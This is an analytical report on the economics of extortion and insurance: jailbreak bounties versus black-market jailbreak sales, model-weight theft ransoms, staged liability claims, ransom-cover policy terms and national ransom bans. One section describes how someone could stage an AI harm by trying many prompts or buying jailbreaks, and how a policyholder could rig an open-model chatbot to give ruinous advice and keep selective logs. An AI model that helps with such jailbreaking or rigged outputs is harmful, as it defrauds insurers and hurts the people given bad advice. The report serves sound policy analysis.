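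A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the commission's proceedings and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. He argued on appeal that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected this argument in March 2025.

OpenAI also requires a confidentiality agreement, so the agreement alone didn't make Uber's payment hush money. But researchers in OpenAI's scheme have permission to test the model, and OpenAI learns what to fix. Uber's hackers had already stolen the data, and Uber paid them partly to keep the theft secret. The same month, the hackers approached the training website Lynda.com, expecting a large sum, and mentioned that a big company had already paid them.

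A bounty can reduce jailbreak sales even if it pays less than selling does. Suppose a dealer has 200 subscribers paying $50 a month for a jailbreak that would work for six months before the developer noticed it. He expects to earn $60,000, so a $25,000 bounty won't tempt him. But it may tempt someone else to look for the same weakness. If that person reports it after one month and the developer fixes it, the dealer earns only $10,000.

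A bounty also increases the number of jailbreaks found, because some people search only because of it. This does little harm if the developer can fix what they report. If the model's weights are already public, a fix can't reach every copy, so the developer has paid someone to find a new jailbreak and promise to keep it secret. If someone has already found a jailbreak and is choosing between the developer and a criminal buyer, the bounty only affects who gets it.

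A researcher who could get $25,000 by reporting a jailbreak and $250,000 by threatening to publish it has a reason to threaten. Ransom insurance can raise the payment for a threat without changing the bounty, so it could draw researchers away from bounty programs. This follows from the bargaining model, but there is no known case of a researcher making that switch because of an insurance policy.

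Insurers probably pay for few ransoms disguised as bounties. Insurance doesn't ordinarily reimburse planned expenses such as bounties. To claim under its extortion clause instead, a company has to tell the insurer about the threat, usually before it pays. That creates a record of what the company is trying to hide, so it would be hard to claim for a ransom while keeping it as secret as Uber did.

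### How liability insurance changes the behaviour of claimants

Someone who claims compensation doesn't have to threaten anyone. Parsons, in *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance* (2003), distinguishes four ways in which liability cover can change behaviour for the worse:

- **Policyholder hazard:** ordinary moral hazard on the insured person's part.
- **Claimant hazard:** people who have been injured, or say they have, behave differently because the defendant is insured.
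- **Jurisprudential hazard:** judges and legislators extend liability because an insurer will pay. Parsons cites a British judge who ordered an 82-year-old man to compensate a young intruder he had shot, and who answered public anger by noting that the man was insured.
- **Underwriting hazard:** insurers lower their standards on risks whose claims arrive years later.

Claimant hazard can involve picking insured defendants over uninsured ones, plotting with the policyholder, faking injuries, or bringing weak cases in the hope that the insurer will settle to save legal costs. Parsons doesn't count picking insured defendants as much of a hazard, because an insurer can predict that injured people will sue whoever can pay. Parchomovsky and Siegelman's account likewise includes people who use insurance to recover losses they otherwise couldn't, and many of those losses are real.

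Defrauding someone else's liability insurer has advantages over defrauding one's own insurer. The fraudster doesn't have to buy a policy. He can claim for pain and suffering, which are hard to disprove, as well as for bills. Liability policies seldom have a deductible, because the law is meant to ensure that injured people are paid even if the policyholder has no money. A friend who holds the policy and falsely accepts the blame may therefore lose nothing. Parsons came across textile workers in the north of England who injured themselves in order to claim.

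A weak lawsuit can make money even when everyone expects it to fail in court. In American "strike suits", law firms and others bought a few shares in a failing company and sued its directors, expecting the directors' insurer to settle. If defending a case would cost $60,000, an insurer may pay $20,000 to end it, and a claimant who spent $5,000 on the suit makes $15,000. An insurer that always fought would spend more on this case but discourage later ones. Kidnap insurers agreed on negotiating rules because they faced the same trade-off.

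Exaggerated and staged claims are best measured in motor insurance. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a memo that applies Parsons's categories to AI, cites a RAND review in which about 42% to 50% of minor motor-injury claims were exaggerated or had no merit. Britain's Insurance Fraud Bureau, an industry body, linked more than 170,000 of 2.7 million motor claims made between October 2019 and the end of 2020, or about one in 16, to suspected staged-collision gangs.

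Claimants in staged collisions also choose targets by their insurance. In New Orleans, federal prosecutors have charged more than 60 people over a scheme in which drivers known as slammers deliberately hit lorries and other vehicles, and their passengers claimed for injuries. Lawyers paid some of the slammers. Lorries carrying goods between American states generally need at least $750,000 of liability cover, while Louisiana motorists need only $15,000 for each person injured.

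These figures don't show how many false claims insurance causes, because motor cover is compulsory, leaving few uninsured drivers for comparison. Directors' insurance offers a better test. According to the memo, when a rule made companies disclose their premiums, courts dismissed a larger share of the shareholder suits against them, which suggests that visible insurance attracts weaker cases. A law requiring AI developers to insure would reveal that they had cover, even if it kept the limits secret.

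### Staging an AI harm

In the AI version, someone would induce a chatbot to produce a harmful output, or pay someone else to do it, and then claim to be its victim. This is safer and cheaper than staging a collision, because he can try a thousand prompts in private and keep the worst answer. If he needs a jailbreak, a subscription costs less than a tank of petrol for one of the cars in the lorry scheme, so the price is unlikely to stop him.

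He will have more trouble proving a loss. People have induced embarrassing outputs and got nothing for them. In December 2023 a visitor to a California car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet for $1, and the dealer didn't honour it. By contrast, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to pay about C$800 to a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. He had asked an ordinary question, relied on the answer and bought expensive tickets.

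*Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, shows how hard it is to prove the same things in a defamation case. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl had the real complaint, soon realised that the output was wrong and never published it. The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, finding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the statement as fact because ChatGPT had warned him about its limits. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

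Nothing suggests that Walters or Riehl staged the exchange, but the court's reasoning would work against anyone who did. An accomplice who prompts a chatbot for a false statement knows that it is false, so the claimant would still need a reader who was really deceived and a loss that followed, which are much harder to arrange than the output. The ruling came from a state trial court and doesn't bind other courts, which could reach a different result where a chatbot gave no warning or the output caused a physical injury.

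Inducing an output can also be an honest way to collect evidence. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copying its articles, OpenAI told the court in 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the results. The newspaper replied that it had only used the products to look for its own work. It alleged that the copying injured it, and the copying would have happened whether or not anyone typed the prompts. The objection that a claim was staged applies only when the output itself is the injury.

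Defendants can also accuse people who were badly hurt of misuse. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in 2025, and the company argued that he had got round its safeguards and broken its terms of use. Getting round a safeguard may show that the safeguard was weak, but it doesn't show that the user staged the harm.

The developer usually has a record of the whole conversation, which can protect it as the dashboard camera protected the driver whom the motorcyclist accused. A log of 900 failed attempts before the harmful answer would defeat most claims. A smart fraudster would therefore avoid jailbreaks and look for an ordinary question that happens to get a dangerous answer. Jailbreak dealers would then gain little from staged claims.

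Logs protect the insurer less when the policyholder is in on the fraud. Suppose a small company runs its own chatbot on an open model and buys liability cover for it. The owner could adjust the bot to give a friend ruinous advice, keep only the logs that support the claim, and share the payout. Parsons describes the same collusion over damaged property, where one friend accepts the blame and the other is paid. The model's developer would have no logs to produce, so the insurer would have to rely on its own audit.

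No staged AI claim appears to be publicly known, either from court cases or from insurers' files. Specialist AI policies are new, so there has been little opportunity to defraud them, and they have no published claims history to check. Fraud could also go unnoticed because insurers settle small claims privately and a successful fraud looks like a genuine accident. The first cases will most likely be small claims against shops and other businesses that use chatbots, where fighting a claim costs more than paying it. If its policy allowed, an insurer could refuse to pay a claimant it could prove had helped stage the incident, but getting that proof would also cost money.

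## Insurance terms that keep money from attackers

An insurer has no contract with the attackers, so it has to use the terms of its customers' policies to limit what attackers can gain. Some useful terms already appear in standard policies, while others exist only in economists' models. The comparison below uses the firm from the earlier examples, which would lose $5 million by refusing to pay a ransom and whose stolen data would sell for $500,000.

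### Limits on ransom cover

The simplest term is a low limit on the ransom an insurer will reimburse. Perdikakis suggests setting it at one of two levels. If the limit is no more than the firm could have paid from its own funds, insurance can't increase what the attacker earns. If the limit is close to what the attacker would get without settling, here $500,000, he earns the least that still gives him a reason to settle.

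These two rules conflict for a firm with very little cash. Suppose the firm can raise only $300,000, its ransom cover is also limited to $300,000, and it has full refusal cover. It will pay no more than $300,000, so the attacker sells the data and the insurer owes $5 million. If the ransom limit were $500,000, the attacker would earn as much from the ransom as from selling the data, but the insurer would save $4.5 million.

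Insurers can only estimate an attacker's outside option. Perdikakis says it depends mainly on how much the stolen data would sell for and on whether the attacker benefits directly from the damage, as a hostile state might. An attacker who has only encrypted an AI model has nothing to sell, so a very low limit would be enough. A thief with a leading developer's weights might find buyers at almost any price, so an insurer would struggle to justify any particular limit.

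Some policies don't cover ransoms. AXA announced in 2021 that its new policies in France would not cover them, and the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, reported in 2022 that policies in Japan normally don't either. Other policies set a sublimit. Kennco's *Hauliers Appendices C and D* (2019), a policy wording for Irish road hauliers, caps extortion cover at €50,000 for the policy period. Even this low cap is more than the median ransom of €35,000 in the Dutch records.

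Insurers can also make the firm pay a percentage of each ransom, an arrangement called co-insurance. In *Change Healthcare Hack*, the cyber insurer Corvus expected sublimits and co-insurance to become more popular. The Geneva Association found that customers had accepted them, which it took as a sign of strong demand for cover.

Co-insurance restrains ransoms less than it seems to. Suppose refusing to pay would leave the firm with $1 million of uninsured losses. If it bears 20% of any ransom, it will pay up to $5 million, because its share would then be $1 million. A 50% share lowers the maximum to $2 million, and full reimbursement up to a $500,000 limit makes it $1.5 million. If the firm instead bears 20% of every loss from the attack, whether or not it pays the ransom, the $1 million is its share of $5 million in total losses, so it will pay up to $5 million, as an uninsured firm would.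 This arithmetic extends Perdikakis's formula, and he does not analyse co-insurance himself.

Another term, reimbursing ransoms afterwards instead of paying them directly, may matter more for firms short of cash. MacColl and colleagues report that most insurers do this. A firm with $1 million in the bank and $3 million of ransom cover can hand over only $1 million unless someone lends it the rest. Perdikakis assumes that the insurer's money is available at once, so his model may overstate how much ransom cover helps attackers of such firms. But the victim can't use cover it has paid for when it needs the money most.

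### Cover for refusing

Perdikakis also recommends covering the full cost of refusing to pay, under a separate limit. Insurers already list these losses separately. A 2023–24 policy from BCS Insurance Company, filed with Kentucky's utility regulator, shows limits of $1 million each for extortion, lost income, and restoring systems and data. If the policy's overall limit allows all three, a firm facing $5 million of harm would pay a ransom of up to $4 million. Cutting the extortion limit to $100,000 would reduce that maximum to $3.1 million, and also raising the other two limits to cover the whole loss would reduce it to $100,000.

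In the model, refusal cover costs the insurer almost nothing because attackers lower their demands and victims rarely need it, but insurers can't count on that. The Geneva Association cites industry data in which victims who refused to pay had interruption and recovery costs three to four times those of victims who paid.

The cover can also fail if the policy's terms delay payment. PropertyCasualty360's *ISO Commercial Cyber Product Replaced* (2021) reproduces the standard American cyber policy, which gives a firm 120 days to submit sworn proof of an extortion or data-restoration loss. The firm can't sue the insurer until 90 days after that. A company with six weeks of cash may have to give in to the attacker before the insurer owes it anything. The policy form from the insurer AmTrust helps a little because it covers the fees of an expert who calculates the loss.

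The same standard policy covers only the losses a firm would have had if it had resumed business as quickly as possible. An insurer could argue that a firm that refused to pay a ransom should receive less, because buying the decryption key would have been quicker. Adding a sentence that says refusing a ransom never counts as delay would remove that risk at little cost.

For AI companies, the largest gap in cover is probably the value of the model itself. Woods and Wolff write in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (2024) that most insurers refuse to cover lost intellectual property and trade secrets, although a policy for some Google cloud customers includes trade secrets. A developer that mainly fears a competitor getting its weights therefore has little insurance for that loss if it refuses to pay a ransom. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that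 insurers are also moving to cap payouts for AI losses in cyber policies. If those caps apply to lost business but not to ransoms, victims will be willing to pay attackers more.

Parametric insurance, which pays a fixed sum when a defined event occurs, would get money to victims sooner. Woods and Wolff describe policies that pay after one hour of a cloud outage, while standard cyber policies typically require eight. But if the firm receives the sum whether or not it pays a ransom, the policy has the same drawback as one with a single limit for all losses. For extortion, the policy would have to pay the fixed sum only if the firm refused to pay the ransom.

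Some cover instead sends money to attackers. SentinelOne, a security company, offered customers a warranty that, according to a competitor, covered only ransom payments. The competitor asked why SentinelOne hadn't simply included "a decent backup program". In the bargaining model, the warranty's entire payout goes to the attacker.

### Conditions on paying

Insurers can also require victims to try everything else first. Under the standard American policy, a firm has to tell the police, establish that the extortion has really happened, try its backups, and make every reasonable effort to notify the insurer before paying. MacColl and colleagues, whose report appeared through RUSI, recommend that British insurers go further:

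- Policyholders should check that the recipient isn't under sanctions, and show in writing that they have exhausted the alternatives.
- They should report the attack to Action Fraud, then the national fraud reporting centre, and to the National Cyber Security Centre before paying.
- Victims and response firms should document their negotiating strategy and its outcome before the insurer pays the claim.
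- Insurers should recommend only response firms that regularly help victims recover without paying, work with the police and follow money-laundering rules.

These terms are meant to stop victims from paying too readily or too much. They build in a delay, which seems to make victims less likely to pay. They also address a conflict of interest. At least one response firm reportedly took a flat fee for negotiating plus a percentage of every ransom it handled, so it earned more when the ransom was higher.

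The evidence that insurers' control lowers ransoms is suggestive but not conclusive. Corvus data cited by the Geneva Association show that average payments fell from 44% of the initial demand in the third quarter of 2020 to 12% a year later. But attackers who expect to negotiate can demand more at the start. A victim that pays 12% of a $4 million demand pays $480,000, which is more than the $440,000 paid by a victim that settles for 44% of $1 million.

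Insurance Times' *The data suggests a turning point in the economics of ransomware* reports that the average claim at the insurer Coalition fell 19%, to £87,000, even as attackers raised their demands. Coalition attributes the drop to insurers' support for victims. But the average also covers email and transfer fraud, which made up 58% of claims, so it doesn't show what happened to ransoms. Gangs are at least aware of insurers. LockBit's ransom note warned victims that "sneaky" insurers never pay the maximum in the contract, though the gang had an interest in getting victims to reveal that maximum.

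Angelo Martino, the negotiator who sold information about his clients' policy limits, advised the gang in private, so written records would not have exposed him. Insurers could reduce the damage a corrupt negotiator can do by approving one offer at a time and not telling the negotiator the policy limit.

Strict conditions can backfire if insurers also apply them to victims who refuse to pay a ransom. *Infosecurity Magazine's The State of Cyber Insurance 2025* quotes research in which 56% of security chiefs reported denied payouts over the previous year, often because their firms could not document their precautions or provide a full timeline of the breach. A firm that expects its insurer to dispute its claim for lost business has more reason to pay the ransom. According to the Geneva Association, many insurers already require consent for paying a ransom but not for refusing one. Insurers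 should likewise require less proof from victims who refuse than from those who pay.

Attackers should also have to prove that they have what they claim to have. Some victims pay just in case. MacColl and colleagues cite JBS, which paid while maintaining that the hackers had compromised no data. The duty to establish that an extortion has happened could be more specific for AI models. A developer could ask the attacker for a run of numbers from a random place in the weights file and compare them with its own copy. This would take little time and expose bluffs, but it would not help after a real theft.

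Insurers could go further and reimburse payments for decryption keys but not for promises to delete data. A warranty from the backup company Rubrik covers encryption but not threats to leak data, though presumably because backups can't prevent leaks. Response specialists told MacColl and colleagues that they advise against paying for deletion, since the victim usually has to notify regulators and customers anyway. This would hurt victims such as a clinic that believes paying is its only chance of keeping patients' records private.

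### Whether to hide the policy

The bargaining model implies that firms should hide generous ransom cover and show refusal cover, but practitioners tell them to hide their insurance altogether.

The practitioners' concern is well founded. In a leaked training manual, the Conti gang told its hackers to search victims' files for words such as "policy", "insurance" and "underwriting". MacColl and colleagues also cite a study of more than 700 negotiations that found a stolen policy severely limits the victim's options. Kidnap insurers have long insisted on secrecy. The standard American kidnap policy, quoted by the trade magazine Rough Notes, requires policyholders to make every reasonable effort "not to divulge the existence of this insurance".

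The secrecy clause in ISO's cyber policy applies only to extortion cover, so a firm can already reveal its refusal cover and hide its ransom cover. Suppose an attacker guesses that the firm has $2 million of each. He demands $5 million, the same as from an uninsured firm. If the firm shows him that it has $5 million of refusal cover, he should lower his demand to $2 million, the amount of ransom cover he still believes it has. To get the demand down to $500,000, the firm also has to convince him that it has only $500,000 of ransom cover, which the secrecy clause forbids.

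In Perdikakis's model of hidden policies, revealing refusal cover alone achieves nothing, because attackers already assume that every firm has full refusal cover and are uncertain only about ransom cover. Real attackers probably assume less, so revealing refusal cover alone should help, but revealing a low ransom limit would still help more. Insurers could rewrite the secrecy clause to let a firm disclose a low limit once an attacker has made a demand. Waiting until then would avoid advertising to other attackers that the firm is insured.

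A firm with generous ransom cover, or a single limit for all losses, should still follow the practitioners' advice to keep its policy hidden from attackers. A firm with little cash has the most to lose from showing such a policy, because the attacker would learn that it can pay more than its accounts suggest. Showing refusal cover helps only if attackers believe it, and nobody appears to have tested whether they lower their demands after seeing it.

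### Terms for AI liability

Liability cover should pay only the people an AI system has injured, and insurers mostly do this already. AmTrust promises to pay damages "on behalf of" the policyholder, so the money need not pass through the policyholder's accounts. Under the standard American policy, a claimant can sue the insurer only after a final judgment or a settlement that the insurer has signed. This stops a company that runs a chatbot from simply accepting blame for a friend's invented injury and having the insurer pay, but it also makes genuine victims wait longer.

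The policy needs a further term because the insurer itself can benefit from paying a ransom. In the earlier example of stolen weights, an insurer facing a $20 million liability bill would gain by adding up to that much to the ransom. The policy could forbid using the liability limit for ransoms, but the insurer and its customer could agree to ignore that clause once both wanted to pay.

Reinsurers could make the promise more credible. They commonly take a fixed share of an insurer's premiums and losses, and Woods and Wolff cite an estimate that half of all cyber premiums ended up with reinsurers by 2020. If a reinsurer paid half of any liability claim but nothing towards a ransom, the insurer would save only $10 million by preventing the leak, so it would contribute no more than that to the ransom. Reinsurers already refuse to reimburse payments to criminals under sanctions. A reinsurer might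 also be tempted to contribute, but one that covers many insurers bears more of the losses from later thefts that a payment encourages.

An insurer could also exclude damages owed to anyone who helped cause the harm. This would add little when the policyholder is honestly fighting the lawsuit, because evidence that the claimant staged the incident would usually defeat it anyway. The exclusion matters when the policyholder is part of the fraud and doesn't want to win the case. It has to require a deliberate attempt to profit, because excluding everyone who bypassed a safeguard could leave a vulnerable user's family without compensation.

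Fighting false claims uses up cover too. In the standard form, defence costs come out of the policy limit, according to PropertyCasualty360. If an insurer spends $300,000 defeating a staged claim under a $1 million policy, $700,000 remains for people with real injuries. Paying defence costs on top of the limit would keep the full $1 million available to them, but the policy would cost more.

After paying a claim, an insurer can usually pursue whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation. The standard policy requires the customer to sign whatever the insurer needs to sue in the customer's name. This could recover money from a corrupt negotiator or a jailbreak seller whom a court can reach. But if insurers recovered one ransom in 20, attackers' income would fall by only 5%. The prospect of recovery can even make an insurer more willing to pay a ransom. After the Colonial attack, the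 Justice Department recovered 85% of the bitcoin, and an insurer that expected a similar result would lose little by paying.

Insurers should also separate bounties from extortion cover. The policy could define a bounty as a reward fixed in advance for a researcher who had permission to test the model and made no threat. The insurer would treat any other payment as extortion, which would carry a duty to notify the police. A researcher who carelessly mentions publication and money in the same email might be reported as a criminal, so the developer needs a clear way to correct such mistakes.

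### Safeguards as a condition of cover

Requiring better security has the best evidence, though it is thin. Woods and Wolff report that one insurer scanned its customers' networks from outside and warned them about weaknesses that ransomware gangs were exploiting. Its ransomware claims fell by 65% between April and September 2020, though the industry's claims surged that year. But this is six months of data from one company with no comparison group, so the fall could have other causes.

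An insurer's reward for better security can also help attackers. According to Taft, the insurer in *Conesys v. Palomar* offered in its quote to remove the reduced limit on extortion losses if the company installed multi-factor authentication. If that limit applied only to ransoms, the insurer was rewarding good security with more ransom cover, which tends to raise demands. Extra cover for the costs of refusing to pay would reward the same customer without helping an attacker.

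Insurers may find it hard to insist on safeguards now. The broker IOA describes cyber cover as plentiful in 2026 and says firms that can show good security can easily get high limits. Woods and Wolff write that when cover was last this easy to get, firms chose the insurers with the shortest questionnaires and the fewest requirements.

*Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned that insurers can't independently examine models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which only selected partners could use. An insurer that can't examine a model has to take the developer's word that it resists jailbreaks. The insurer can more easily check protections against theft, such as who can copy the weights file and whether the developer logs each copy, because those checks don't require using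 the model.

### Terms and routes compared

American cyber insurance policies normally require policyholders to try restoring from backups and to notify the insurer. They also normally give the insurer control over settlements and the right to sue wrongdoers. Sublimits on ransom payments are common, but full cover for losses from refusing to pay and a written definition of "last resort" are not. Few terms of the specialist AI policies are public, so there is little to compare.

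In the table, "tested" means someone measured results after introducing the term, "modelled" means an economist derived the effect, and "argued" means the effect rests on reasoning or expert opinion. "Worse" marks a term that makes a route easier for the attacker. A dash means no clear effect.

| Term | Victims pay more often | Victims pay larger ransoms | Insurer prefers payment | Firms neglect security | False claims |
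|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low limit on ransom cover | Argued | Modelled | – | Argued | – |
| Firm pays a share of the ransom | Argued | Argued | – | Argued | – |
| Full refusal cover, separate limit | Argued | Modelled | Worse (modelled) | Worse (modelled) | – |
| Consent, vetted negotiators, written proof | Argued | Argued | – | – | – |
| Proof of what the attacker holds | Argued | Argued | – | – | – |
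| Showing refusal cover and a low ransom limit | – | Modelled | – | – | – |
| No liability money for ransoms | – | Argued | Argued | – | – |
| Insurer must sign settlements | – | – | – | – | Argued |
| No cover for claims by participants | – | – | – | – | Argued |
| Recovery from attackers | – | Argued | Worse (argued) | – | Argued |
| Bounties separate from extortion cover | Argued | Argued | – | – | – |
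| Required safeguards | Argued | Argued | – | Tested (one insurer, no comparison group) | – |

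## Laws on ransom payments and their insurance

A law is public and applies to every insurer at once, whereas an insurer that tightens its terms alone may lose customers to rivals, and attackers may never learn of the change. Governments have used three kinds of rule: bans on paying ransoms, bans on insuring the payment, and duties to report an attack or a payment.

A ban on insuring ransoms sets the ransom cover, M_r, to zero in the bargaining formula for the most a firm will pay, b + M_r − M_b. A ban on paying lowers that maximum by the penalty the firm expects. Suppose an uninsured firm would lose $5 million by refusing to pay and sees a 50% chance of a $2 million fine if it pays. It will still pay up to $4 million. If the attacker could sell the data for $500,000, the expected fine would have to exceed $4.5 million to prevent a deal.

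Meurs and colleagues mention another proposal, a tax on ransom payments. With a 25% tax, the same firm would pay the attacker at most $4 million and the government $1 million. However, the government could only tax payments it knew about.

### Bans on paying

Italy adopted all three kinds of rule against kidnapping. Law 82 of March 1991 orders prosecutors to freeze the assets of the victim and close relatives, voids insurance that covers a ransom, and punishes people who hide a kidnap from the authorities. Kidnaps for ransom became rare in the following years, but this is weak evidence that the law worked. They had peaked in the late 1970s and were already far below that level by 1991. The official count also depends on families reporting kidnaps, and the threat of having their assets frozen gives them a reason not to.

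Two American states have banned ransom payments by public bodies. Since November 2021, North Carolina has barred state agencies and local governments from paying or communicating with hackers who encrypt their data, so officials cannot stall or ask for proof. Florida's ban took effect in July 2022 and covers state agencies, counties and municipalities, so Lake City, which paid a ransom in 2019, could not legally do so again. Nobody appears to have measured either law's effect on attacks. Comparing the number of recorded attacks before and after Florida's ban would be misleading, because the same legislation required local governments to report ransomware within 12 hours, which should raise the number recorded.

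Britain plans a broader ban. On 3 December 2026 the government said it would bar the whole public sector and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs, from paying ransoms (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites a BBC report that the ban will also apply when attackers only steal data, and that violators will face fines. The government intends to include the ban in a forthcoming National Security Bill.

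It is uncertain whether the ban will deter attackers. In the Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), 72% of survey respondents supported the ban and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the bodies it covers. Only 233 people and organisations responded, and they had chosen to take part. Zorz reports that some participants at a RUSI workshop in early 2025 doubted that attacks would fall much, because most attackers take whatever victims they can get and British ones are probably a single-digit percentage of the world total. If British victims supplied 6% of a gang's income and those covered by the ban supplied a quarter of that, perfect compliance would cost the gang 1.5% of its income. Jamie MacColl, lead author of the 2023 study of insurers, was also sceptical that the ban would change attackers' behaviour (RUSI's *UK moves forward with plans for mandatory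 reporting of ransomware attacks* (2025)).

A small loss of income might still lead a gang to skip banned victims, since it often has access to more networks than it can extort, but only if it can tell who they are. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that the government will tell infrastructure operators that the ban covers them but won't publish the list, for security reasons. A spokesperson did not answer when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is barred from paying. Attackers can recognise a hospital but may not know that the government considers a little-known company critical. Hidden insurance policies have the same weakness.

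Exceptions would weaken the ban in another way. If a hospital may pay a ransom only when patients are in danger, attackers have a reason to endanger them. In the consultation, 43% of respondents favoured allowing exceptions and 40% opposed it. Supporters mostly cited threats to life and to critical services.

A ban on ransom payments also doesn't give victims the means to recover without paying. The government announced £90 million in support of the ban, but the money is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which the ban won't cover. A council banned from paying ransoms has no use for ransom cover, so it would do better to spend the premium on cover for recovery and interruption.

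### Bans that depend on the recipient

American sanctions law prohibits payments to particular people and groups. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control warned in October 2020 that this includes ransoms, and that it could also penalise insurers, negotiators and banks that help a victim pay. It can fine payers even if they didn't know the recipient was under sanctions. In September 2021 the office said it would treat good security and prompt reporting to the police as reasons for leniency.

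Sanctions have clearly influenced insurers, who otherwise approve most payments. The effect of sanctions on gangs is harder to see, because a gang can change its name. Researchers have linked Evil Corp, which the United States put under sanctions in 2019, to several later kinds of ransomware with new names. Enforcement is limited in Britain, where paying a sanctioned gang is already illegal. According to Martin, the authorities there opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026.

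### The case for banning ransom cover

Anne Neuberger, then the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, wrote in the Financial Times in October 2024 that insurers should stop reimbursing ransoms because this encourages payments that fund crime. In May 2021, AXA decided to stop covering ransoms, but only in new French policies. Perdikakis traces the decision to similar complaints by French officials. AXA kept covering the cost of responding to and recovering from attacks, so in the bargaining model's terms it removed ransom cover and kept refusal cover. The change could have provided a useful test, but AXA has not published a comparison of ransoms before and after it.

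In *The Case for Banning (and Mandating) Ransomware Insurance* (2021), American legal scholars Kyle Logue and Adam Shniderman proposed making a similar division compulsory. They would forbid insurers from reimbursing ransoms, except where an attack threatens life or limb, and require property and casualty insurers to cover the other costs of ransomware. Like other critics, they argue that paying a ransom often costs insurers less than restoring the victim's systems.

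The second half of the proposal matters because a ban on ransom cover alone would leave a firm willing to pay as much as if it were uninsured. Under the ban, the firm that would lose $5 million by refusing will pay at most $500,000, from its own funds, if it has $4.5 million of refusal cover. Without refusal cover, it will pay up to $5 million.

A legal limit on ransom cover also has an advantage over a limit in an insurer's own contracts, because attackers can know it without reading any policy. When policies are hidden, demands depend on how much ransom cover attackers expect, and a legal cap of $500,000 would stop them from expecting more. Perdikakis therefore recommends a regulatory cap, but not a complete ban.

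### Small firms, hidden payments and displaced attacks

A ban on ransom cover would do most harm to firms without enough cash to match what the attacker could get for the data. Such a firm might survive if it had refusal cover, which pays for the losses that follow from refusing a ransom, provided that the insurer paid before the firm's money ran out. Without refusal cover, the firm would go bankrupt over a small ransom that an insurer could have paid. A government that banned ransom cover and left refusal cover to the market would expose every small firm with only a cheap policy to this risk.

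Victims may also hide banned payments. One organisation told the Home Office that penalties could push incidents underground, and other respondents worried that companies would pay through entities abroad. An attacker who receives a secret illegal payment can then demand more money for not revealing it. A ban on insuring ransoms is easier to enforce than a ban on paying them, because insurers hold licences and keep accounts that regulators can inspect. But an insurer could still cover a ransom without knowing it. ProPublica reported in 2019 that two American data-recovery firms that advertised their own technology had usually just paid the hackers and charged the victims a large fee on top. An insurer could reimburse such a bill as a recovery cost.

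Attackers might also move to victims outside the ban. Britain's ban would leave out most companies, and Zorz raises this possibility for private ones. Other respondents to the consultation objected that, under rules with a size threshold, criminals could attack firms below it or keep their demands under it. A ban on ransom cover could apply to every company in a country, but gangs could still favour countries without such a ban.

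Meurs and colleagues linked insurance to larger payments but not to more frequent ones, so a ban on ransom cover might make payments smaller but prevent few of them. MacColl and colleagues do not advocate banning payments outright and would prefer insurers to enforce stricter practice. They also criticised the British government's blanket advice against paying, which they believed had left victims and insurers without agreed rules for negotiating (The Record's *No evidence ransomware victims with cyber insurance pay up more often*).

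Governments have taken steps short of banning ransom payments. In 2023 the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group of countries that cooperate against ransomware, declared that central government funds should not be used to pay ransoms. BCLP's *From target to fortress* reports that in October 2024 the group endorsed guidance for victims, written under Britain's lead with help from insurers.

### Duties to report

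France regulated ransom cover after AXA had dropped it. A law of January 2023, in force since 24 April that year, lets an insurer pay a business for losses from a cyberattack only if the business files a criminal complaint within 72 hours of learning of the attack. Parliament first considered applying the rule only to ransoms, but the final version covers every insured loss from an attack.

The broader version can help an attacker. Suppose the firm in the example has $5 million of refusal cover and $500,000 of ransom cover. If it misses the deadline, it loses both, and the most it will pay rises from $500,000 to $5 million. An attacker who could read the policy could therefore gain by drawing out private negotiations for three days. If the firm had only $2 million of ransom cover, missing the deadline would instead lower the most it would pay from $7 million to $5 million. A rule that made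 only the ransom cover depend on the complaint would avoid the increase in the first case.

Australia requires ransom payments to be reported but doesn't forbid them or insurance for them. Under the Australian Government's *Cyber Security Act 2024*, the duty to report has applied since 30 May 2025 to businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million and to those responsible for critical infrastructure. They must report a payment within 72 hours, even if someone else made it on their behalf, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Mandatory ransomware and cyber extortion payment reporting*, so payments by insurers and negotiators count. There is no minimum amount, and gifts, services and data also count as payments, according to MinterEllison's *Mandatory ransomware payment reporting obligations in force*.

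Britain's planned reporting duty is weaker than its first proposal. Officials had wanted every victim to report, and victims outside the ban to tell the government before paying so that it could block payments to sanctioned groups. The December 2026 plan covers only medium and large organisations. They would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days, and disclose any payment within 24 hours of making it, according to CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure*. That would be too late for police to prevent the payment, though they can sometimes recover the money, as the Justice Department did after the Colonial attack.

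Neither country has published evidence that reporting reduces attacks or ransoms. The reports could at least supply data that the Dutch police files lacked. An Australian report must describe the business, the incident, the demand, the payment and the communications with the attacker, but MinterEllison doesn't list the victim's insurance among the required details. If each report also gave the policy's limits for ransoms and lost business, and the amount the insurer reimbursed, researchers could compare victims with different cover.

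### An experiment and a simulation

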